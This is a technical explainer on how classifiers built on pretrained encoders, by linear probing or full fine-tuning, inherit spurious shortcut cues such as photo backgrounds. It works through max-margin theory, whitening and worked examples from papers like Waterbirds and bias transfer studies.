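# How linear probes and fine-tuned classifiers inherit shortcuts from pretrained encoders

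## What it means for a classifier to inherit a shortcut from its encoder

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called features. A company or laboratory trains the encoder once on a very large dataset, a step called pretraining, and releases it. Other people then build classifiers on it for tasks such as sorting birds or reading chest X-rays, using far less data than they would need without it. But the features can also respond to things that are irrelevant to those tasks, such as a watermark, the background of a photograph, or the signature of a particular scanner. A classifier has inherited a shortcut if it depends on such a thing because of its encoder's pretraining. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) call this bias transfer in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) use a broader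 term, catastrophic inheritance, in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*. It covers any serious harm that biased pretraining data pass on to later tasks, including privacy leaks and security holes.

This kind of reuse is now common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and traced which models were adapted from others. One IBM language model, granite-3.1, had 146 descendants. Developers intend some encoders to be reused unchanged. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an image encoder with seven billion parameters, keeps it fixed across tasks from object detection to depth estimation, and reports that strong results do not require retraining it. A flaw in such an encoder could reach every system built on it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation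 Models* (2021) raised the possibility that systems adapted from one model all fail in the same way, and called for research on the extent to which they do.

### The bird classifier

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built Waterbirds, a test case in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They combined bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another. The waterbirds include gulls, puffins and ducks, and the backgrounds show either open water or forest. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

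The bird's shape and plumage are core features, since they determine the label. The background is a spurious feature, or cue, because it correlates with the label in these data but does not determine it. Ducks do spend their time on water, so the background is still informative, and a rule that used only the background would label about 95% of the training images correctly. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that such correlations tend to change when the data come from somewhere else. A rule that relies on the background is a shortcut. It fails on minority examples, in which the cue points to the wrong label. Training data contain few of these examples; waterbirds on land account for 56 of the 4,795 training images.

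*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses one formula for the two common ways to build the bird classifier from a pretrained image encoder. Let g(x) be the features of photograph x, and let v, the linear head, be a list of weights, one for each feature. The classifier's score is v · g(x), the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight. A positive score means waterbird and a negative score means landbird.

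In linear probing, the builder trains only v and does not change the encoder. The features are frozen, meaning that a given photograph gets the same numbers before and after training. In full fine-tuning, the builder trains v together with all the encoder's weights, which start at their pretrained values, so the features change too. We call the pretraining data the source data and the bird photographs the target data.

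The word "probe" has another use, which causes some confusion. Researchers often train a linear classifier on an encoder's features to find out what information the features contain. They train it to predict some property, record its accuracy and then discard it. This probe is mathematically the same kind of object as the bird classifier, but its purpose is to measure the features, while the bird classifier is built for its predictions.

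### Encoded, used and inherited

A person who calls an encoder biased may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the encoder encodes the background. The evidence for it is a probe that successfully predicts water or land from the features. This test is easy to pass. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why one should expect this. A wide enough random network produces so many different features that some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of the input. In their simulation, a linear readout recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. So to show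 that pretraining put the cue into the features, a researcher needs to compare the result with that of the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder.

Measuring how much a cue moves the features gives information that probe accuracy does not. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) measured this in frozen features from CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. The images came from UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which the background and a second object are both spurious cues. Pairs of pictures with the same class and background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630, where 1 would mean that their features point in the same direction. The average fell to 0.589 for pairs with the same class but different backgrounds, and to 0.584 for pairs with the same background but different classes. Changing the background therefore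 shifts these features about as much as changing the class.

A trained classifier may ignore information that its encoder encodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that features can hold leftover information that later computation never uses. In a study of hair-colour classifiers, *BiasFlow* (2026) similarly explains that a probe predicting gender from the features measures how recoverable gender is, but does not show whether the hair-colour classifier relies on it.

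To show that the classifier uses the background, we have to change the background, keep the bird, and see whether the output changes. Measuring accuracy can't show this. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) has a small example that carries over to birds. Suppose T is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and N is 1 for a water background and 0 for land. One classifier outputs T as its score, and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives 0 to a landbird on land, 0.5 to a landbird on water, 1 to a waterbird on land and 1.5 to a waterbird on water. Both classifiers rank every waterbird above every landbird, and with a cutoff of 0.75 neither makes a mistake, but swapping the background changes only the second classifier's score.

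Klein found the same thing in practice with probes trained on the frozen features of two language models to separate biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses. In the training data, gender matched occupation 90% of the time. On one of the models, 65 probes were statistically equivalent in accuracy. When Klein changed only the gendered words and first name in a biography, these probes' scores moved by between 9% and 42% of the distance between the average surgeon and nurse scores. Because such edits can alter more than the cue, Klein had two other language models screen each one, and also measured the effect of harmless synonym swaps, which moved the scores very little.

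A classifier can rely on a shortcut without having inherited it from its encoder. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a standard image network on Waterbirds and got 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. This is good evidence of a shortcut, but it does not show that the shortcut came from pretraining. The background also predicts the label in the training images, so a network with random starting weights might have learned the same rule. To show inheritance, researchers have to keep the target data and training method fixed, change the starting weights, and find that the reliance shrinks or disappears.

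The obvious alternative starting point is an untrained network, which Salman and colleagues use for some of their tests. But an untrained network differs from a pretrained encoder in many ways, including general accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, therefore added a closer comparison. They trained one encoder to classify faces as men or women, and three control encoders to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. Then they fine-tuned all four, and an untrained network, on the same new tasks. If the classifier that starts from the gender encoder shows more gender bias than those that start from the controls, the extra bias must come from what the encoder was pretrained to do, rather than from pretraining in general. An even better comparison uses two encoders that share an architecture and a training recipe and differ only in whether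 the cue was correlated with a label in the source data. Comparing pretrained encoders with each other is almost indispensable for linear probes, since few people would build a classifier on the frozen features of an untrained network.

### Whether the target data contain the cue

How much a classifier can inherit depends on what the target data reveal about the cue. Three cases come up throughout the literature.

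When the cue correlates with the label in the target data, as in the Waterbirds training set, using the cue helps the head fit the labels regardless of the encoder's history. Inheritance is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how much more the classifier relies on the cue than one with a different starting point would.

In balanced target data, the cue appears equally often in every class. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model that describes both correlated and balanced data by the probability that the label and the cue agree. Each takes the value 1 or −1. The probability is 0.9 in the training data, where the cue strongly predicts the label, and 0.5 in the test data, where it gives no information about the label.

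In the remaining case, the cue is absent from the target data. For example, no image has a watermark, or every bird stands against the same grey card. A classifier can still come to depend on a cue that never occurs in its training data, and a small invented example shows how.

Suppose many dog pictures in the source data had a yellow square in the corner. The encoder has a feature that responds to fur, and because the square appeared with dogs, the square also raises this feature by 1.5. Another feature responds to feathers. Someone then trains a linear head on the frozen features to tell cats from birds, using photographs without squares. Cats have a fur value of 1 and a feathers value of 0, and birds have the reverse. The natural head is fur minus feathers, which gives cats positive scores.

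| Photograph | Fur | Feathers | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | cat |
| Bird | 0 | 1 | −1 | bird |
| Cat with square | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | cat |
| Bird with square | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | cat |

The head puts weight on fur because fur helps classify the target images, and since the encoder links the square to fur, the head also responds to the square. Full fine-tuning could in principle break that link, but no photograph in the target data trains the model to do so. Salman and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment, with yellow squares on the dog photos in ImageNet.

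The outcome depends on which features encode the cue. A different encoder might have a third feature for yellow squares and a fur feature that squares don't affect. The third feature is 0 in every target photograph, so a head with the smallest weights that classify those photographs correctly gives it a weight of 0, and squares have no effect on the output. A probe could detect the square perfectly in either encoder, but only the classifier built on the earlier encoder uses it.

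Balanced target data would fix the original head. With squares on half the cats and half the birds, fur becomes unreliable, and the head can switch to feathers alone, which the square does not affect. But suppose the square also lowered the feather feature by 1.5. All four kinds of photograph would then lie on a single line, in the order bird, cat, bird with square, cat with square, and no choice of weights could separate the cats from the birds. A linear head can only reweight the features it gets, but fine-tuning can change them.

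### Measures of reliance

The experiments in this field mostly report one of three numbers.

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any group of test data, where each group is one combination of label and cue. Waterbirds has four such groups. In the UrbanCars study, each group combines the class with two cues, and a linear head on frozen CLIP features had 81.18% accuracy overall but 38.71% in its worst group. A low worst-group accuracy suggests that the classifier uses the cue, though some groups may simply contain harder pictures.

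The gap in false positive rate is the difference between two groups in how often the classifier makes one kind of error. For the bird classifier, it is the difference between the share of landbirds on water that are called waterbirds and the share of landbirds on land that are. Wang and Russakovsky apply this to faces. For example, among people without bags under their eyes, they measure how much more often the classifier predicts bags for women than for men.

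The share of correctly classified test images that a classifier gets wrong once the cue is added comes closest to a direct test of whether it uses the cue. Salman and colleagues write this share as the probability that C(T(x)) ≠ y, given that C(x) = y, where C is the classifier, x is an image, y is its correct label and T adds the cue. They call it the attack success rate, a term from research on deliberate sabotage of models. In the cat-and-bird example, every bird prediction flips and no cat prediction does, so with equal numbers of each the rate is 50%. Some predictions may flip because a patch covers part of the picture, so the rate needs to be compared with that of a classifier whose encoder was pretrained without the cue.

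All three measures require someone to have thought of the cue beforehand, either to label the test images by it or to insert it. An ordinary test set, a random held-out portion of the target data, has the same mix of cue and label as the rest. In the Waterbirds training mix, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so 60% accuracy on them lowers the average by only about half a percentage point. If the target data contain no yellow squares, neither does the test set, and the cat-and-bird classifier scores 100%. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, warn that flaws in an encoder typically go undetected in such validation and surface only after deployment. They describe a COVID-19 classifier with 88.6% balanced accuracy overall that wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from one of its two sources.

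## Why a linear classifier on fixed features favours large spurious directions

A bird classifier built on an encoder's features tends to rely on the background of a photograph much more when the background changes those features a lot. This is because the usual training methods lead towards the linear head with the smallest weights that fits the target data, and a large feature needs only a small weight.

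### How training picks one head out of many

Most linear probes are logistic regressions. For a training example with features g(x) and a label y that is 1 or −1, the head v has margin m = y(v · g(x)). The margin is positive when v classifies the example correctly, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side. Logistic regression minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)) over the training examples.

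Encoders often produce so many features that some linear head classifies every training example correctly. The data are then linearly separable, and this loss has no minimum. Doubling the weights of a head that makes no mistakes doubles every margin and lowers the loss, however large the weights already are. Training therefore settles only the direction of the head, meaning the proportions between its weights.

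To see which direction wins, suppose the weights may have a norm of at most R, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For large margins the loss on an example is almost exactly e^(−m), which shrinks so fast that the examples with the smallest margins contribute nearly all of the total. Say that one direction has a smallest margin of 0.10R and another has 0.11R. At R = 1,000 these are 100 and 110, and the loss at a margin of 100 is e^10, or about 22,000, times the loss at 110. As R grows, the best direction is the one whose smallest margin is largest. This is the max-margin classifier. If we rescale it so that its smallest margin is 1, it solves a simple problem:

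minimise the sum of squared weights, subject to m ≥ 1 for every training example.

Two common procedures lead to the max-margin classifier. One is L2 regularisation, which adds τ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, with τ made very small so that the weights can grow. The other is to run gradient descent for a long time without a penalty. At each step, an example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to e^(−m), where m is its margin, so the examples with the smallest margins soon determine the direction of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) is the standard source for the proof that this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. The error can fall as slowly as 1/ln t after t steps.

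### A worked example

Let the core feature be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the cue be 5 for a water background and −5 for land. Call their weights a and b. If bird and background always agree, every training example imposes the same condition, a + 5b ≥ 1. Using only the core feature requires a = 1, which gives a squared norm of 1, while using only the cue requires b = 0.2, which gives 0.04. The smallest squared norm, about 0.038, comes from using both, with a = 1/26 and b = 5/26. For a waterbird on water, the core feature then adds 1/26 to the score and the cue adds 25/26. For a waterbird on land, the score is 1/26 − 25/26 ≈ −0.92, so the head misclassifies it as a landbird.

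One waterbird on land in the training data imposes the condition a − 5b ≥ 1. Adding this to the earlier condition, a + 5b ≥ 1, gives 2a ≥ 2, so a ≥ 1 and the smallest-norm head is a = 1 and b = 0. This single minority example removes all reliance on the cue, even if the cue matches the label in 999 others. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from the puzzle that real classifiers use the cue even though the max-margin classifier ignores it on this toy dataset, which seems to contain everything that matters about birds and backgrounds.

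Real features have many more than two dimensions, though. Every photograph differs from the others in pose, lighting and countless other ways, and a head can use these differences to get one particular photograph right. Suppose each of k minority examples has a private noise feature with a value of 20 for that example and 0 for every other. A weight of size r/20 on this feature raises the example's margin by r and adds r²/400 to the squared norm. The problem is now to

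minimise a² + b² + kr²/400, subject to a + 5b ≥ 1 and a − 5b + r ≥ 1.

At the optimum both conditions hold with equality, so a = 1 − 5b and r = 10b. Substituting these gives a squared norm of

(1 − 5b)² + b² + kb²/4.

Its derivative is zero at b = 20/(104 + k). The cue therefore supplies 5b = 100/(104 + k) of the score of a majority example, and the core feature supplies the rest. A new waterbird on land shares none of the training examples' private features, so its score is a − 5b, which equals (k − 96)/(k + 104).

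| Minority examples in training (k) | Cue's share of a majority example's score | Score of a new waterbird on land | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | −0.92 | landbird |
| 10 | 0.88 | −0.75 | landbird |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.02 | waterbird, barely |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.82 | waterbird |

All four heads classify every training example correctly. With 10 minority examples, the head gets each one right because that example's private feature adds 1.75 to the margin, enough to outweigh the misleading background. These private features do not help the head classify new photographs. Giving them only to the minority examples was a simplification, but it matters little. If all 1,000 training examples have private features, the new waterbird on land scores −0.73 with 10 minority examples and 0.07 with 100.

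The same algebra works for a cue of any size s and private features of any size L. The cue's share of a majority example's score is

1 / (1 + 1/s² + 4k/L²).

The classifier mislabels a new example with a flipped cue when this share is more than one half, or equivalently when 1/s² + 4k/L² < 1. This requires the cue to be larger than the core feature and the minority examples to be few or easy to memorise.

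This formula also shows how a linear probe can inherit a shortcut from its encoder. Suppose we train a head on each of two encoders, one with s = 5 and one with s = 1. Both heads use the same photographs, including 10 minority examples with L = 20, so only the encoder differs. A probe for the background would be perfect on both encoders. But the cue's share is 0.88 with s = 5 and 0.48 with s = 1, and the waterbird on land scores −0.75 with s = 5 and 0.05 with s = 1.

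### The cost of a direction depends on its variance

Real encoders don't have separate features for the bird and the background, so a more general version of the argument uses the covariance matrix of the features, which gives how much each feature varies over the target data and how the features vary together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λ_k is the variance along direction k.

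Let x_k be an example's position along direction k, measured from the average, and let w_k be the head's weight on that direction. Whitening divides each position by its standard deviation, giving z_k = x_k/√λ_k, so that every direction has a variance of 1. To keep the score the same, the weight has to change to u_k = w_k√λ_k, because then u_k z_k = w_k x_k. Rotating the axes does not change the sum of squared weights, so this sum is

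Σ w_k² = Σ u_k²/λ_k.

Holstege and colleagues use this form. Since z_k has variance 1, the size of u_k measures how much direction k typically moves the score. The penalty for a given amount of influence is therefore proportional to 1/λ_k. If the data in the worked example were balanced, the core feature would have variance 1 and the cue variance 25, so the penalty for the same influence would be one twenty-fifth as large through the cue.

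This derivation doesn't require separable data or a tiny penalty. With an ordinary L2 penalty, logistic regression minimises the average loss plus τ Σ u_k²/λ_k, which still penalises low-variance directions more. A strong penalty can even increase reliance on the cue, because it keeps the weights near zero, where every example has about the same influence on them. The head then points along the average of y times the features. If the cue agrees with the label in 90% of examples, that average is 1 for the core feature and 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the cue, so the cue supplies 20/21 of a majority example's score. This happens even in two dimensions with no noise features, where the max-margin classifier would ignore the cue.

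Whitening the features before fitting the head sets every λ_k to 1 and so removes the discount on large directions. Holstege and colleagues worked out what remains. In their model, the core feature is the label plus normal noise of variance σ², and the cue is γ times the sum of the background, coded as 1 or −1, and equally strong noise. There are q further noise features and n training examples, with equal numbers in the two classes. Let ρ be the rate at which cue and label agree minus the rate at which they disagree. As q and n grow, with their ratio settling above 1, the max-margin head on whitened features approaches fixed weights on the core feature and the cue. In an average majority example, the two contribute

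core feature: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

cue: ρσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²).

These contributions do not depend on the cue's size γ, and they equal those from an ordinary least-squares regression of the label on the two features. With 90% agreement (ρ = 0.8) and σ = 0.1, the contributions are 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the cue. With σ = 1 they are 0.40 and 0.24, so a head on whitened features still relies substantially on the cue when the core feature is noisy. This is statistically reasonable, because the background then carries information about the label that the bird's measured shape does not. If the core feature has no noise and there are fewer features than examples, the weight on the cue is exactly zero.

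When there are about as many features as examples, some directions have almost no variance in the training data, and whitening inflates them until the head can use them to memorise the examples. Holstege and colleagues estimate the eigenvalues with a correction that limits this inflation. In simulations with 1,000 examples, a cue of size 5 and noise of length 20, the corrected method gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples. With more noise features than examples, it lost accuracy but still did much better than the ordinary head.

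### Memorising the exceptions

The classifier favours the cue in the worked example because the cue is large, but it can also favour a cue that is less noisy than the core feature. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied a core feature and a cue of the same average size, where only the core feature is noisy. With a core variance of 1, noise puts about one example in six on the wrong side of the boundary. A head that uses only the core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all n training examples, so its squared norm grows in proportion to n. A head that uses only the cue has to memorise just the minority examples, so its squared norm need only grow with their number. If they are rare enough, the head that uses the cue has the smaller norm.

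Their theorem assumes that the core feature's variance is at least 1 and the cue's is at most 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples. It also assumes that the noise features have a total variance of at most n_maj/600², and that there are at least 100 minority examples, which make up no more than one in 2,001 training examples. Given enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has, with high probability, a worst-group error of at least 2/3. Without noise features, the worst-group error is below 1/4 in the limit of infinite data if the core feature's variance is 1, the cue has no noise, and each group has the same total weight in the loss.

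These conditions imply a training set of at least 200,100 examples, so the theorem mainly proves that such a failure is possible. Experiments suggest that the failure happens under much milder conditions. Sagawa and colleagues ran the Waterbirds images through a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18, expanded its output with random projections, and fitted a logistic regression that gave every group equal weight. With 90 projections, the worst-group error was 26.6%. With enough projections to fit every training image, it was at least 42.4%.

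Giving more weight to the minority examples does not help in the separable case. Counting an example 100 times multiplies its loss by 100, but margins grow without limit during training and eventually make any such factor irrelevant. The conditions m ≥ 1 do not change, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Deleting majority examples does change the problem, because a head based on the core feature would then have fewer examples to memorise.

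One might hope that a perfect core feature would solve all this. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, proved that it need not. In their data the core feature equals the label exactly, the cue is B or −B, and there are d − 2 noise features with a variance of 1. Let k be the number of minority examples among n training examples. They assume that

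- n is above some constant, and k is less than n/10;
- d is at least C₁ k log(3n);
- B is greater than C₂√(d/k),

where C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(3n), the cue contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the core feature does. On new minority examples the classifier is right at most half of the time. The noise in each example has a length of about √d, so the condition on d plays the same part as a small value of 4k/L² in the worked example.

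The proof also covers heads with fewer weights than training examples, where d = τn and τ is below 1. The result still holds for a large enough B if k is smaller than both n/10 and τn/(C₁ log(3n)). This matters because many people blame shortcuts on overparameterisation, which means having more weights than a model needs to fit its training data. The theorem does not give values for its constants, so one can't use it to check whether a particular dataset is at risk. Puli and colleagues also trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and 90% agreement between cue and label. It classified every training example correctly. On new data, it was right for about 90% of majority examples and about 30% of minority examples. After 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was still below chance on a test set with the correlation reversed. Some of this reliance on the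 cue may come from training that had not yet converged, since gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier so slowly.

The same paper shows that if there are fewer features than examples, a head that gives every training example the same margin must, with probability 1, use the core feature alone. This explains why whitening works so well in the noiseless case. On whitened and centred features, the sum of squared weights equals the sum of squared margins divided by n − 1. Minimising the sum of squared weights therefore discourages margins larger than 1, such as those that majority examples get from a helpful background.

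### Hard examples and short training runs

A max-margin classifier can use the cue even without memorising anything. If the minority birds in the two-dimensional example are easy ones, with core features of 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, the conditions are a + 5b ≥ 1 for the majority and 2a − 5b ≥ 1 for the minority. The smallest-norm head that meets both is a = 2/3 and b = 1/15, and the cue supplies a third of a majority example's score. A typical bird with a flipped background still gets the right label, with a score of 1/3, but the head's output now depends on the background.

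Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew and argue that it arises naturally. A larger sample contains more unusual birds, and separating them takes larger weights. They found that the norm of the max-margin classifier grew with the number of training examples, both on random features of handwritten digits and on a set of small photographs. They do not derive this pattern. Since the minority is a small sample, a head needs much smaller weights to separate it than to separate everything. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the cue to classify much of the majority and uses core features just strongly enough to separate the minority.

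To make sure that nothing else caused the reliance, they restricted their theorem to tasks that should be easy. Core features determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and test data. The cue takes two values, B and −B, is independent of the core features within each class, and has a coordinate of its own. Let W_all be the norm of the smallest head that separates all the training data with core features alone, and W_min the norm of the smallest that separates just the minority examples. For B = 1, the max-margin classifier's weight on the cue lies between

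1 − 2√(W_min/W_all) and W_all/W_min − 1.

If the two norms are equal, the upper limit is 0 and the head ignores the cue. If W_min is one hundredth of W_all, the weight is at least 0.8, and flipping the cue turns a margin of 1 into −0.6 or less. The lower limit is uninformative unless W_min is less than a quarter of W_all. In this theorem the cue has a size of only 1, but the head relies on it because the core features need large weights to classify the hardest examples. The effect therefore depends on the cue's size relative to the margin that core features provide.

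Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, reach a related result with weaker assumptions about the data. They consider a frozen encoder whose features divide neatly into core features, which separate the classes perfectly, and other features that correlate with the label. A max-margin classifier that uses only the core features has some training examples closest to its boundary. If the other features alone would separate those examples correctly, then a max-margin classifier trained on all the features gives the other features some weight. This is because a small weight on the other features raises the margin of all the closest examples, while examples further away can lose a little margin without falling below the old minimum, so the smallest margin increases.

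For bird photographs, the classifier will therefore give the background some weight if the birds that are hardest to classify have the expected background. The lemma establishes only that this weight is not zero, and it may be too small to change any prediction. But the lemma does undermine the practice of training a probe to predict a property such as gender and then deleting the direction it finds. By this argument, that direction will often include features of whatever else correlates with gender in the data.

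Nagarajan and colleagues also found a cause of reliance, which they call statistical skew, that does not depend on the max-margin classifier. At the start of gradient descent, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps move the weights towards the average of y times the features. In the worked example with 90% agreement, this is the direction (1, 4), as it is with a strong L2 penalty. Later steps correct the mistake, but each example contributes less to the gradient as its margin grows. In their easy tasks, when there is no geometric skew, the ratio of the cue's contribution to the core features' contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The ratio is larger when the cue agrees with the label more often, and it is zero when the data are balanced.

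They isolated the effect in neural networks by duplicating training images. Their control dataset contained each image twice, once with a cue that matched the label and once with a cue that did not. They then copied the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies do not change which examples are hardest to separate, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. But the networks trained on the data with the extra copies were more vulnerable when the cue changed at test time.

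### Where the account applies

Linear models do not always favour larger features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained models on data with two features, a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut that was up to 64 times larger. Linear models relied on the shortcut little more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Adding a hidden layer of nonlinear units greatly increased this reliance. They also proved, for an idealised model of very wide networks, that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their sizes.

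The result differs here because the two classes overlap and there are no noise features with which to memorise the exceptions, so no linear head separates them. Logistic regression then has a finite solution. If we make the shortcut 64 times larger, the best weight on it becomes 64 times smaller and every prediction stays the same. A cue's size affects a linear head only when something favours small weights, such as separable data, a penalty on the weights, or a short training run. Linear probes on modern encoders usually meet at least one of these conditions, because they have hundreds or thousands of features and people often fit them with an L2 penalty.

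A linear classifier can also learn a shortcut without maximising the margin. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained to minimise squared error on clustered data. Suppose the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, each cluster has variance σ² in every direction, and a cluster contains a fraction π of the data. The weight on that cluster's direction then has size π/(σ² + π). With σ² = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. So when examples vary a lot within clusters, the common combinations of bird and background dominate the head. Lim and colleagues also considered a penalty on large scores, which others had proposed to stop margins from growing. As this penalty becomes very strong, logistic regression approaches the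 same direction as squared error, so it still favours the common clusters.

The whitened limits of Holstege and colleagues support the same conclusion, since the cue keeps some weight in them whenever the core feature is noisy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression, avoiding the cue trades off against predicting well on data like the training data. Accuracy on an ordinary test set can therefore require some reliance on the cue.

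Only experiments can show whether the cues in real encoders are large enough. Holstege and colleagues found that the variance of real features is very unevenly distributed, and that ordinary probes put their weight mainly on the directions with the most variance. But they had already fine-tuned these encoders on the biased target data, so pretraining alone may not be responsible. A large direction also need not be spurious. Whitening helped on Waterbirds but made no clear difference on a language task in which the cue was the presence of a negation word.

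Mertia and colleagues found on UrbanCars that changing the background moved CLIP's features about as far as changing the class did, which suggests a relative size closer to 1 than to 5. Cues of that size may still cause errors when there are several of them. If a core feature and two spurious cues all have size 1 and always agree in training, each gets a weight of 1/3. Flipping one cue gives a score of 1/3, so the prediction stays correct, but flipping both gives −1/3, so the prediction is wrong.

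All of these results concern target data in which the cue varies and correlates with the label. If the cue is absent from the target data, it has no variance and there are no minority examples to memorise. The head v with the smallest norm is a weighted sum of the training examples' features, because any part of it perpendicular to all of them would increase the norm without changing a margin. If a watermark moves the features by a vector D, the score changes by v · D, which is therefore zero when D is perpendicular to every target example's features. The yellow square on the cat and bird photographs was not perpendicular to them, because it overlapped with the fur feature. Neither whitening the target data nor training for longer would reveal such an overlap.

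## What full fine-tuning changes, in theory and in direct comparison with linear probes

Full fine-tuning can remove an inherited shortcut if the target data contain enough examples in which the shortcut cue predicts the wrong label. If the cue never appears in the target data, fine-tuning tends to reduce the model's reliance on it, but not to zero. If the cue predicts the label in the target data, a fine-tuned classifier often relies on it more than a linear probe on the same encoder does.

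### Weights that the target data never correct

Salman and colleagues explain why a shortcut can survive fine-tuning by considering a single linear classifier with no separate encoder. Its weights w start at the values they reached on the source data, and fine-tuning adjusts them on the target data. For an example x with a label y of 0 or 1, the gradient of the logistic loss is

(σ(w · x) − y) x,

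where σ turns a score into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, so each step adds a multiple of x to w. However long the training runs, the total change is a weighted sum of target inputs, and any part of w that is perpendicular to all of them keeps its pretrained value. Such a part can always exist if there are fewer target examples than input dimensions. Squared error leads to the same conclusion, because it changes only the number in brackets.

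We can see this with two input coordinates. Let the first be 1 for a cat and −1 for a bird, and let the second be 1 if the photograph has a yellow square and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose pretraining left the weights w = (0.5, 2), and we fine-tune with squared error towards scores of 1 for cats and −1 for birds. If the target data has no squares, the inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the first weight rises to 1 and the second stays at 2. The classifier now fits the target data perfectly, but a bird with a square scores −1 + 2 = 1, the same as a cat without one.

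Suppose half of the cats and half of the birds now have squares added. The plain photographs have no error at w = (1, 2), but a cat with a square scores 3 instead of 1, and a bird with a square scores 1 instead of −1. Both scores are too high by 2, so the two gradients are 2 × (1, 1) and 2 × (−1, 1), which add up to (0, 4). The next step lowers the weight on the square and leaves the weight on the animal unchanged. The weight on the square keeps falling until w = (1, 0).

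The same reasoning covers a cue that always agrees with the label. If we code waterbirds and water backgrounds as 1, and landbirds and land backgrounds as −1, the only inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so training can only change both weights by the same amount. A classifier that starts at (0.5, 2) ends at (−0.25, 1.25), and one that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). The first gives a waterbird on land a score of −1.5, the same as before fine-tuning, and the second gives it 0. Minority examples let training change the difference between the weights too, which moves w towards (1, 0) at a speed proportional to their share of the data.

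An L2 penalty shrinks all weights, including those that the training data don't affect, but usually slowly. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one set of cat-and-dog classifiers for about 100 steps, with a penalty of 0.00005 and a learning rate of at most 0.005. These settings would shrink such a weight by less than 0.1%. With the logistic loss, the weight on the animal also keeps growing, so it may eventually exceed the weight on the square even though the latter hasn't changed.

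The argument is only approximate for a deep network. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so training on yellow flowers can change its response to a yellow square in the corner. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, planted cues carried over with full fine-tuning, though less than with frozen features.

### Why a frozen encoder is harder to correct

With a frozen encoder, balanced target data still produce a correcting gradient, but it updates only the head. Let c be the difference between the average features of the two classes, and let D be the change that the cue makes to the features. A head v is unaffected by the cue if v · D = 0, but it can then use only the part of c perpendicular to D, which has length |c| sin θ, where θ is the angle between c and D.

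At 90 degrees, a head that does not use the cue keeps the full difference between the classes. At 30 degrees it keeps only half, so it needs larger weights, which also amplify the noise in the features. At 0 degrees it keeps none, as in the earlier example where all four kinds of cat and bird photographs lay on one line. Between 0 and 90 degrees, the best head for balanced data usually still relies partly on the cue, because removing that reliance entirely would reduce accuracy too much. This is probably why Salman and colleagues could correct a planted cue with balanced data when they fine-tuned the whole network, but not when they trained only the head.

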